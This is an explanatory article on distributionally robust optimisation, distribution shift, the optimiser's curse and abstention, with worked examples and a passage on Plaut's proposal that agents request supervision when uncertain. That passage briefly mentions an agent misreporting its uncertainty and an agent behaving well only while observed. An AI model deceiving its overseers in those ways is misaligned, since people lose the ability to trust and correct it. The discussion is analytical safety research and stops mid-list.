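# Distributionally robust optimisation and abstention outside the training domain

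## How optimisers end up outside the data they were built on

Distributionally robust optimisation and abstention are two ways to keep a machine-learning system from acting badly, and confidently, on inputs unlike its training data. Robust optimisation changes the training objective to prepare the system for the worst of several possible environments, not only the one that supplied the data. With abstention, a deployed system declines to predict, stops, or passes the decision to a person when an input looks unfamiliar. Both methods address the problem that training tunes a system to a sample, and good performance on that sample is weak evidence of good performance on cases it leaves out.

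### What training data settle

A supervised learner receives pairs (x, y): an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and a label y, such as a doctor's diagnosis. Theory treats the pairs as independent draws from one probability distribution P, the training distribution. Ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest average loss over the n pairs,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. The name for this procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given enough data, the average comes close to the expected loss under P, so a low value is good evidence about new draws from P. It is much weaker evidence about any other distribution Q that the system may meet in use. Any difference between P and Q counts as a distribution shift.

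How bad a shift can get depends on the support of P. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines the support as the set of inputs x for which every open region around x has positive probability under P. The definition uses regions because any single image has probability zero under a continuous distribution. Chen and Xia show that P determines the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), only where P puts probability. If Q puts some of its probability outside the support of P, the average of P(y | x) over Q can take any value.

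Two models that agree on every input in the support of P and disagree everywhere else have the same expected loss under P, and no amount of further data from P will distinguish them. Which one a developer ends up with depends on the architecture, the starting weights and other incidental details of training.

### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y), and distribution shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

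Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but P(y | x) does not, which is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Contrast and brightness differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out that in theory the best classifier also stays the same. ERM can still go wrong, because it minimised the average loss over a mix of inputs that no longer applies.

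In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more patients have it. The true figure may well be above 5%, because the model's predictions on ambiguous images still reflect August's base rate.

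The relation between input and label can also change, which is called concept shift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after it began to raise false alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the same model around each health system's first Covid case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before to 21% three weeks after, and total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. They did not measure accuracy, and they note that cancelled elective surgery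 had left a sicker population on the wards, so some of the rise came from a change in inputs.

Finally, a system may meet inputs outside the support of its training distribution. Diseases missing from a training set come close to this. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in a 2019 international contest for classifying images of skin lesions, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each diagnosis) fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses absent from training were especially hard to classify. Differences in cameras, image artefacts and the mix of patients also contributed to the fall, but only the missing diagnoses left the classifier with no correct label to choose.

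Real shifts are usually mixtures, and the mixture matters because the remedies differ. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, fitted a model that predicts employment from demographic data in West Virginia. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. To divide up such a drop they construct a shared distribution over inputs, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where both states have plenty of people. The loss then splits into three parts:

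- Maryland may have more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia. Reweighting the old data can help.
- People with the same characteristics may have different chances of a job in the two states. That calls for new labels from Maryland, or for extra features that make the relation stable.
- Maryland may have people whom the West Virginia data rarely or never included. Somebody has to go and survey them.

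### Selection favours error

In all these cases the shift came from outside the system. A system that searches for the best option also causes a shift itself, because the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose estimate is too high.

*The Optimizer’s Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. Suppose a company compares ten projects, each actually worth £100,000. Its estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of £10,000. The highest of the ten estimates will average about £115,400, so a company that picks that project and believes the estimate should expect to be £15,400 short. The expected shortfall grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten (Smith and Winkler, 2006; reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*).

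For the proof, call the option with the highest estimate A and the option with the highest true value B. A's estimate minus A's true value is at least A's estimate minus B's true value, because B's true value is at least as high as A's. That difference is at least B's estimate minus B's true value, because A has the higher estimate. If estimates are unbiased, this last difference averages zero, so the overestimate of A averages zero or more.

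Ten equal options are the worst case for the curse. If one option is far better than the rest, it usually wins even without an inflated estimate. But as the gap between options grows, the curse fades more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found that with three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, even though the best option wins 73% of the time. Errors shared by all the options do less harm because they raise or lower every estimate together.

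The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes the optimiser's estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make its decision a poor one. With ten equal projects, the company loses nothing by its choice and goes wrong only if it budgets on the forecast.

The choice itself gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose ten options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth. The tenth comes out on top about 44% of the time, not 10%, and its estimate is then too high by about 0.9 on average. Even if its true value is 0.2 lower than the others', it still comes out on top more than a third of the time. A learned model's estimates are similarly less precise where training examples are sparse, so a search for the action with the highest predicted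 value tends to land there, and more so the harder it searches. ERM has a mild form of the problem because it selects the model that looks best on a finite sample. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists overfitting and the "error-maximization effect" among other fields' names for the same thing.

Smith and Winkler propose blending each estimate with a prior expectation before comparing them, giving noisier estimates less weight. Choosing by the blended values removes the optimiser's curse if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities. Where data are merely scarce, more data will eventually outweigh a poor prior. Outside the support of the data, there are no observations to correct the prior, so the choice depends entirely on what the designer assumed.

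### The coffee robot

Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley illustrates the difficulty in the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* with a robot that learns to make coffee. During training, the work surface holds only mugs and ingredients, but in use somebody has left a vase on it. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral as far as the training data shows, so the robot could have perfect estimates for every situation in training and still have no basis for going round it. This is the gap that Chen and Xia describe formally, with a reward in place of a label. If the shortest path to the mug runs through the vase and the learned objective gives vases no weight, an efficient robot will break it.

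In one real case, an agent was trained on CoinRun, a video game used to test learning agents. The coin sat at the far right of every training level, and by the end of training the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles as skilfully as before, but it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level.

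Plaut accepts that adding vases to the training data would solve the vase problem, but he doubts that this approach scales, because nobody can list every situation a general-purpose system will meet, and new situations will keep arising after training ends. Broader training is still useful because it makes unfamiliar inputs rarer, but some will remain, and the training data will not determine what the system should do about them.

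Plaut raises practical objections to another possible solution, having a human check each action before it takes effect. AI systems will outnumber people, and even with one supervisor per system, human reactions may be too slow to vet every step. A second AI system could do the checking, but it would have its own training data and could fail on unfamiliar inputs in the same way.

Plaut proposes supervision on request. The agent should recognise an unfamiliar or uncertain situation, ask for help, and behave cautiously until help comes, by doing nothing or following a safe fallback. One person could then supervise many systems. Where a risk is unavoidable, the supervisor decides whether to take it. Plaut concedes that if there are too many agents per supervisor, even these requests may be more than the supervisors can handle. He responds that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting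 without at least partial supervision, though he expects commercial pressure to do so. He also concedes that an agent with bad aims could misreport its uncertainty. He intends the method as part of training an agent to behave well, not as a way to detect one that doesn't.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the system can recognise unfamiliar inputs. The detector is usually a learned system too, so Plaut's objection to AI supervisors has some force here as well. The proposal is still an improvement if noticing that an input is unfamiliar is easier than knowing how to value it. That seems likely when the input contains a new vase, but it is less obvious when a coin has moved a few squares to the left.

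Plaut starts by arguing that a system which behaved badly in training would presumably not have been released, so bad behaviour in use probably reflects some difference between the two settings, known as distribution shift. He lists exceptions. Some faults were already present in training, and developers either missed them because they were rare or saw them and let them pass. Several agents that are each safe alone can do harm together. The technical problems behind privacy have little to do with shift. He also counts as shift some things that others might not, including adversarial prompts that defeat a language model's refusals, and the change from being watched to being unwatched. The second example stretches the idea a good deal, because an agent that behaves well only under observation may recognise its new circumstances perfectly well.

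### Hedging and abstaining

The two technical responses are hedging, for when the designer does not know Q, and abstention, for inputs on which the system has no good answer. Hedging replaces the average loss under one distribution with the worst expected loss over a chosen collection of distributions, the ambiguity set, and trains or plans against that. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that abstains by marking unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" and giving them no risk score, whereas the alarm at Michigan kept sounding until a committee turned it off.

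A method of either sort can be judged by what it guarantees, what it assumes, and what happens when the assumption is false. A standard correction for covariate shift, for example, multiplies the loss on each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. With the right ratios, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of any fixed model's loss under Q, provided that P(y | x) has stayed the same and P gives positive probability wherever Q does. Lipton and colleagues describe a case where P(y | x) changes, in which a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic. The reweighted model would keep applying the old odds, and the doctor could not tell this from its output. If Q contains inputs outside the support of P, the ratio's denominator is zero for those inputs and there are no training examples to reweight.

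## Training against the worst distribution in a set

Reweighting the training data requires knowing the distribution Q that the system will meet. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) requires only a set of candidates. Write R(θ, Q) for the expected loss of a decision θ when cases come from Q. The decision might be the weights of a neural network or the size of an order for stock. DRO looks for the θ that solves

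minimise over θ: sup { R(θ, Q) : Q in U },

where U is the ambiguity set and the supremum is the highest expected loss that distributions in U can produce. The usual picture is a game in which the designer picks θ, and an imaginary adversary who knows θ then picks the most harmful Q in U. If U contains only the distribution of the training data, DRO is the same as ERM. If U contains every distribution, the adversary can put all the probability on the single worst case.

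DRO guarantees that if the Q met in use lies in U, the expected loss under Q cannot exceed the worst-case expected loss that DRO minimised, but choosing U is difficult.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the method to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on a seller who must order stock before knowing demand. The seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and chooses the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that the worst one for the seller allows only two levels of demand, and that an order chosen for that distribution does badly under more likely ones. Much of the later work instead starts from the observed data and lets U contain every distribution within a certain distance (the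 radius) of the data.

The decision theory behind DRO is the maxmin expected utility of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989). It accounts for a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. A set of probabilities can explain this preference, but no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can, because red and blue cannot both have less than an even chance. If the chance of red might be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the known urn.

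Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, but the axioms don't specify which set to use. Kuhn and colleagues also cite psychological and neurological evidence that people dislike unknown odds, but this is weak support for building the same dislike into a machine. The guarantee is a better reason for using the rule, provided that U is well chosen.

### Reweighting the data

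An f-divergence measures how unevenly one distribution reweights another. Suppose each of the n training cases has a weight wᵢ, where the weights average 1 and case i counts wᵢ times as much as in ordinary training. The divergence is the average of φ(wᵢ), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Taking φ(w) = w log w gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and φ(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The ambiguity set contains every reweighting whose divergence is at most the radius ρ.

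For the chi-squared divergence, the worst case has a neat formula. Write wᵢ = 1 + dᵢ. The dᵢ average zero and their squares average at most ρ. If m is the ordinary average loss, the reweighted loss equals m plus the average of dᵢ(ℓᵢ − m), where subtracting m changes nothing because the dᵢ average zero. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that last average is at most √ρ times the standard deviation s of the losses, and it reaches this limit when dᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ − m. The worst-case loss is therefore

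m + √ρ · s,

exactly, as long as none of the weights comes out negative. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, give a similar argument for any smooth φ, for which the formula is an approximation at small radii. The adversary adds weight to cases with above-average loss, in proportion to the excess. A training program can find these weights afresh at every step and then update the model on the reweighted cases.

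Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from a blunter rule, under which no case may count more than 1/α times its normal weight. The adversary's best reply is to give the maximum weight to the worst share α of the cases and nothing to the rest, so CVaR is the average loss over that share. An equivalent formula is easier to optimise:

CVaR = min over η: η + (1/α) · average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0).

The best η is a threshold, the level of loss that only a share α of the cases exceed.

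Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on nine cases and 1.0 on the tenth, while model B has a loss of 0.3 on all ten.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Chi-squared DRO, radius 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.30 |
| Average over the worst fifth (CVaR, α = 0.2) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Single worst case | 1.00 | 0.30 |

ERM selects A, while the other criteria select B. A's losses have a standard deviation of 0.27, so chi-squared DRO switches to B once the radius passes about 0.17. At that point the adversary can raise the tenth case's weight from 10% to 22% of the total. CVaR switches to B once α falls below 0.45.

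Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, prove that CVaR is also an upper bound on the average loss in every group that makes up at least a share α of the population, including groups that nobody has identified. The bound holds because averaging over one such group multiplies its members' weights by at most 1/α and everyone else's by zero, which the rule allows. If the ten cases represent the population, model A's average loss is therefore at most 0.55 in any group that makes up at least a fifth of it. A chi-squared set gives model A a looser bound of 0.73, because the radius of 4 needed to include every such group also allows more lopsided reweightings.

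None of these figures measures performance on a case with zero weight in the data. The adversary can only multiply weights, so an eleventh kind of case, such as the vase in front of the coffee robot, would keep a weight of zero. Model B's loss on it could be 0.3 or 1,000 without changing a number in the table. B looks like the cautious choice only for changes in the mix of the ten cases.

A larger radius doesn't help, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to something absent from the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) conclude in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that if the training distribution is continuous, a Kullback-Leibler set around a finite sample cannot contain even the distribution that generated the sample. Gao and Kleywegt note that a few divergences, such as Burg entropy,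 allow some probability for unseen cases, but the amount depends only on the radius and not on how unusual the case is.

They trace the problem to f-divergences ignoring how similar two cases are. In their example, a camera has lost contrast, so the decision-maker has only a greyer version of the true image. They compare its histogram of grey levels with those of the true image and of an absurdly dark one. By Kullback-Leibler divergence, the true image is further from the grey version (5.05) than the dark one is (2.33), so any set wide enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The divergence compares the number of pixels at each level but ignores that level 100 is nearer to level 101 than to level 255. Wasserstein distance accounts for this, and by that measure the true image is much nearer than the dark one (30.7 against 84.0).

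### Moving the data

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. If one of ten equally weighted cases moves by 2 units, the average distance is 0.2. In a Wasserstein set of radius r, the adversary may move the training cases anywhere, including to inputs that never occurred in training, as long as the average distance is at most r.

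Searching through all these distributions looks hopeless, but a dual formula simplifies it. If d measures the distance between cases, the worst-case loss equals

min over λ ≥ 0: λr + (1/n) Σ sup over z of [ℓ(θ, z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)].

Here λ is the penalty per unit of distance. Each training case zᵢ moves to the point where the loss minus this penalty is highest, and the best λ is the one at which the moves use exactly the total distance allowed. This leaves a separate search for each case and a single number to tune. Gao and Kleywegt prove the formula under very general conditions. They also show that the worst distribution, if there is one, moves each training case to a single new point, except that it may split one case between two points.

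The formula leads quickly to a useful bound. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, in which case L is a Lipschitz constant of the loss. At a price of L, no journey is worth its cost, so every case stays put and the expression reduces to the average loss plus rL. Since the true value is a minimum over prices, it can be no higher:

worst-case loss ≤ average loss + r · L.

If the radius is 0.1 and L is 3 for model A and 0.5 for model B, the bounds are 0.49 for A and 0.35 for B. If the two values of L were swapped, the bounds would be 0.24 for A and 0.60 for B, and A would look better. The ten losses in the table are not enough to tell which model has the lower bound, because they do not show how fast each model's loss rises between and beyond the cases.

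For some linear models, including logistic regression, the bound is exact. Blanchet and colleagues review results in which the adversary may move the inputs but not change the labels, and L is a norm of the model's weights. DRO then means minimising the average loss plus r times the size of the weights. Statisticians already used such penalties, known as regularisation, to prevent overfitting. In DRO, the strength of the penalty, r, is the distance that the data may move.

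Adversarial training, which protects models against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, fits the same framework. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, describe common versions as DRO with a travel cost that is zero for any move up to a distance δ and infinite beyond it. During training, a simulated adversary moves every input by up to δ in the most damaging direction. An ordinary Wasserstein budget limits only the average travel cost, so the adversary can move a few cases a long way and leave the rest alone. Birrell and Shen also study hybrid sets, in which the adversary both moves cases and reweights them.

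Wasserstein sets can therefore cover inputs outside the support of the training distribution, but only under assumptions about those inputs. The bound requires the loss to change by at most L per unit of distance everywhere, including where there are no data. The linear results and adversarial training also assume that each input keeps its original label as it moves. If adding a vase to a scene changes the right action, the set contains scenes with vases that are labelled with the wrong action.

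### How large a radius

The radius r can guard against sampling error or distribution shift, and there is much better evidence for how to choose it for sampling error. Even without shift, a finite sample misrepresents the distribution it came from. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show how to choose r so that the set contains the training distribution P with any chosen confidence, such as 95%. With the same confidence, the minimised worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the decision's expected loss on new draws from P. This remedies the optimiser's curse, because the designer can plan around a loss estimate that is unlikely to be too low.

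The required radius shrinks slowly in high dimensions. According to Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, it falls in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n cases in d > 2 dimensions. Halving it takes 2^d times as many cases, which is about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and 10³⁰ in a hundred. A radius large enough for the guarantee to hold would usually be far too cautious.

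Blanchet and colleagues describe a way round this. The set only needs to contain some distribution for which the best θ is the same as under P, rather than P itself. The radius can then shrink like 1/√n. They concede that the resulting estimate of θ still has a bias of about the same size as its sampling error, and that its variance in large samples is no lower than with ERM. DRO therefore has no advantage if the only goal is an accurate estimate of θ in large samples. The arguments for using it apply when samples are small, models are complex or the worst-off are a concern.

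A radius calibrated to sampling error shrinks to zero as data accumulate, which removes any protection against a change in the distribution itself. Protecting against a future shift requires a radius that stays above zero, but the training data do not determine how large it should be. Two hospitals could have identical records up to today, even though one will face an epidemic next year. Any rule that computes a radius from those records gives both hospitals the same one. Blanchet and colleagues say that the choice depends partly on the decision-maker's attitude to risk and is "not purely a statistical problem".

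The information has to come from elsewhere. In an investment example, Blanchet and colleagues use option prices, which show how much traders expect each asset to fluctuate. The designer can then make it easier for the adversary to change the returns that traders consider volatile than the ones they consider safe. This approach relies on the traders' forecast of the shift, so it will be wrong when their forecast is wrong.

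Li, Mao and colleagues bound the excess loss of ERM and of DRO with a fixed radius r when the distribution shifts. Excess loss is the loss in use minus the lowest loss that any decision could achieve there. For ERM, the bound is L·D plus terms that all the methods share, where D is the Wasserstein distance between the training distribution and the distribution met in use. For DRO, D is replaced by the distance from the new distribution to the nearest one in the set, which is zero once the set is wide enough. But the DRO bound also includes a penalty, the amount by which an adversary with radius r can raise the loss of the decision that is best for the training distribution.

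That penalty can cancel the whole benefit, as one of their examples shows. The decision θ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − θz|, and every training case has z = 1. ERM picks θ = 1, which has no loss in training. The worst-case loss in a set of radius r is 1 − θ(1 − r), so DRO also picks θ = 1 for any radius below 1. If z is then 3 in use, both methods have a loss of 2. For any radius above 1, DRO picks θ = 0, which ignores z and has a loss of 1 whatever happens.

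### Choosing an acceptable loss instead

Robust satisficing avoids fixing a radius. Long and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, have the designer name an acceptable expected loss τ, which must be at least the lowest average loss achievable on the training data. The method then looks for the decision with the smallest k such that, for every distribution Q,

R(θ, Q) ≤ τ + k · (distance from the training data to Q).

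The number k measures fragility, or how fast the loss can rise above the target as the distribution moves away from the data. The inequality covers all distributions, however remote, but *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) explains that this need not make the method overly conservative, because the excess loss is divided by the distance and can therefore be larger for remote distributions.

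Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, prove that k never exceeds the Lipschitz constant L. They set τ slightly above the lowest average loss on the training data, for instance by 10%, a figure that a manager can understand much more easily than a Wasserstein distance. In their experiments, robust satisficing did better than ERM with small samples and under shift, and its results depended less on the exact setting than DRO's.

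In the example with loss |1 − θz|, robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 selects θ = 0.4. If z does not change, its loss is 0.6, while ERM and DRO with a small radius have zero loss. If z rises to 3, its loss is only 0.2, compared with 2 for the other two methods. If z falls to 0.5, its loss is 0.8, compared with their 0.5. Robust satisficing therefore has a higher loss when nothing shifts, but its loss changes more slowly with z. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the shift, which has not yet been observed.

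The general bound of Li, Mao and colleagues has the same structure, with k·D in place of L·D and the tolerance as the penalty. They compare the two robust methods when the designer knows something about the shift. If the designer knows its size but not its direction, DRO has the smaller upper bound, because the designer can set the radius to exactly that size. If the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can have the smaller bound. If the designer overestimates the size, the theory does not show which bound is smaller. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss, but their simulations of inventory problems broadly agree with the theory. In these simulations, robust satisficing costs less than DRO when stock is cheap to order in advance and demand rises much more than planned.

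It's debatable how far satisficing avoids the problem of choosing a radius. Li, Mao and colleagues cite work by Wang and others (2025) showing that, for a broad class of convex problems, every target τ corresponds to some radius at which DRO reaches the same decision. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that satisficing generally beat robust optimisation on well-known datasets when both parameters were set by cross-validation. But cross-validation tests a model on held-back training data, so it can't measure how well the model would handle a shift in distribution. A target is easier to choose in practice than a radius, but the guarantee still depends on the unknown distance to the new distribution.

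A newer variant, in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), keeps the target but limits the actual cost instead of the expected cost. The amount by which the cost may exceed the target grows with the error in the prediction used to make the decision.

### Outliers and oversized sets

A method that concentrates on the cases with the highest loss will also concentrate on mistakes in the data. If the tenth case in the table is a typing error, model A is better, but CVaR picks B because of the error.

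Zhai and colleagues tested CVaR and chi-squared DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both methods did worse than ERM, on average and for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. They then trained an ordinary model and deleted the 200 cases with the highest loss, doing this five times in total to remove 1,000 of the 5,049 cases. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable.

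Deleting hard cases removes real but unusual people along with errors, so that result alone doesn't show that errors were the cause. The researchers ran a more convincing test by randomly flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which barely affected ERM but made both forms of DRO much worse.

The proposed remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The results below are for CelebA, a set of face photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair.

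| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0% | 53.9% |
| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| CVaR with DORO | not compared here | 72.2% |

DORO also made training steadier than CVaR did, though less steady than ERM. The standard deviation of average accuracy over the course of training was 11.5 percentage points with CVaR, 4.0 with DORO and 0.7 with ERM. However, the researchers chose the final models using validation data with group labels, which the method is supposed to do without, and they found no satisfactory way to choose models without the labels.

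DORO cannot distinguish an error from a rare person whom the model serves badly, since both have high losses. As ε increased, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose, peaked at ε = 0.5%, and then fell. The theoretical guarantee is weakest for small groups. It bounds the worst group's loss by the larger of two quantities, one of which is (3/α) · σ · √(ε/(1 − ε)), where α is the smallest group's share of the data and σ is an upper bound on the root-mean-square loss. For CelebA, where α is about 0.8%, this quantity is about 27σ at ε = 0.5%, whereas the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a bound of about 11σ without any robust training.

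Blanchet and colleagues explain why robustness to errors and robustness to shift require opposite treatments of awkward cases. Classical robust statistics is designed for data that were corrupted before the analyst saw them, so it uses the most favourable distribution near the data and gives awkward cases less weight. DRO is meant for shifts that happen after the decision, so it gives those cases more weight by using the least favourable distribution. A high loss can justify either response, so the designer can't choose between them from the loss alone.

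Sets that are too wide cause a different failure. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) identifies a critical radius beyond which, for at least one model, the worst-case loss equals the highest loss on any possible input and so no longer depends on the training data. The CelebA experiments suggest that a set can be too wide well before this point. In theory, α must be 0.8% to cover the smallest group, but both forms of DRO achieved their best worst-group accuracy at a much larger α, which means a much smaller ambiguity set.

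### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic problem with f-divergence sets. Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate, so each case has a loss of 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The adversary can then increase the loss only by shifting weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the size of the increase depends only on how many answers are wrong. With a chi-squared radius of 0.25, a model with 10% errors has a worst-case error rate of 25%, and a model with 20% errors has one of 40%. Hu and colleagues prove that the order never reverses, so until the worst-case rate reaches 100%, the model with the lowest worst-case error is also the one with the lowest ordinary error. In the table of models A and B, the order could reverse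 only because the losses took values between 0 and 1.

Because the error rate changes in jumps, developers train on a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss. With a substitute, DRO could produce a different classifier from ERM, but Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems that rule out much of this difference. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO with the usual substitutes yields a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, just as ERM does. For limited models with a single numerical output, any solution that DRO training reaches is also one that ERM could reach with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. Under mild conditions, minimising the steeper loss still favours the classifier that is best for the training distribution, and mainly adds sensitivity to outliers. DRO can make a real difference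 in regression, where the loss used in training is often the one that matters in use.

The theorems don't imply that DRO always returns the same network as ERM. On CelebA, CVaR lowered average accuracy by 12 points and raised worst-group accuracy by about as much. With finite data and an imperfect model, changing the loss can change which errors the model makes, but the method doesn't ensure that the change is useful. Hu and colleagues compared ERM with DRO on eight datasets, using linear models and a Kullback-Leibler set. DRO had a higher ordinary error rate on all eight. When they let an adversary change the class proportions, DRO did better than ERM on only two.

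Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight every case separately, so they sort the cases into groups and give all the cases in a group the same weight. Suppose two models each get 10% of cases wrong, but one spreads its errors evenly and the other makes them all in one small group. An adversary who reweights single cases can do equal harm to both models, but one who reweights whole groups can do much more harm to the second, so DRO with groups favours the first. On a dataset for predicting income, the grouped version cut the worst-case error rate from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The designer has to supply the groups. They suggest using classes, or the times and places of data collection, because cases collected together are likely to become more or less common together. Group DRO develops this idea, using an ambiguity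 set that contains every mixture of the chosen groups.

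## Training for the worst-off group

Group DRO lets the adversary reweight whole groups, as Hu and colleagues suggested, but sets no limit on how far the reweighting can go. The designer divides the training data into m groups, such as photographs of blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women. If P_g is the distribution of cases in group g, the ambiguity set contains every mixture

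q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_mP_m,

where the weights q are never negative and add up to 1. A group that makes up 1% of the training data may therefore make up all of the data in use.

The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when the group with the largest loss has all the weight. The worst-case loss is therefore the loss of the worst group, and group DRO trains the model to minimise it.

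Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this set includes distributions further from the training data than a typical f-divergence set does, but gives the adversary fewer choices. For example, the adversary cannot single out a few mislabelled cases within a group. Every training case needs a group label, but the finished model can be used without one because the group is not one of its inputs.

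### How the weights change

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained at each step on whichever group was doing worst, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm instead gives every group a weight that changes gradually. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss.

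Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.5. The losses below are invented, but the weights are calculated from them.

| Step | Majority loss | Minority loss | New majority weight | New minority weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

In step 1 the algorithm multiplies the majority's weight by 1.11 and the minority's by 1.82, giving 0.55 and 0.91, which it rescales to 0.38 and 0.62. The model then trains mainly on the minority, whose loss falls. By step 3 the majority is the worse-off group, so its weight starts to rise again. It rises only slightly because the weights reflect all the losses so far, and the minority's total loss is still 1.3 higher than the majority's. Under ERM, a minority that made up 5% of the data would have kept a weight of 5% throughout.

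In practice the algorithm estimates the losses from small random batches, and training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM. If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, the gap between the model's worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

### Group DRO in neural networks

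Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually goes with the correct label. They made one group for each combination of clue and label.

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Of the waterbirds, 95% appear over water, which leaves only 56 on land.
- CelebA, the set of face photographs from the DORO experiments, has 162,770 training images. Only 1,387 of them show blond men.
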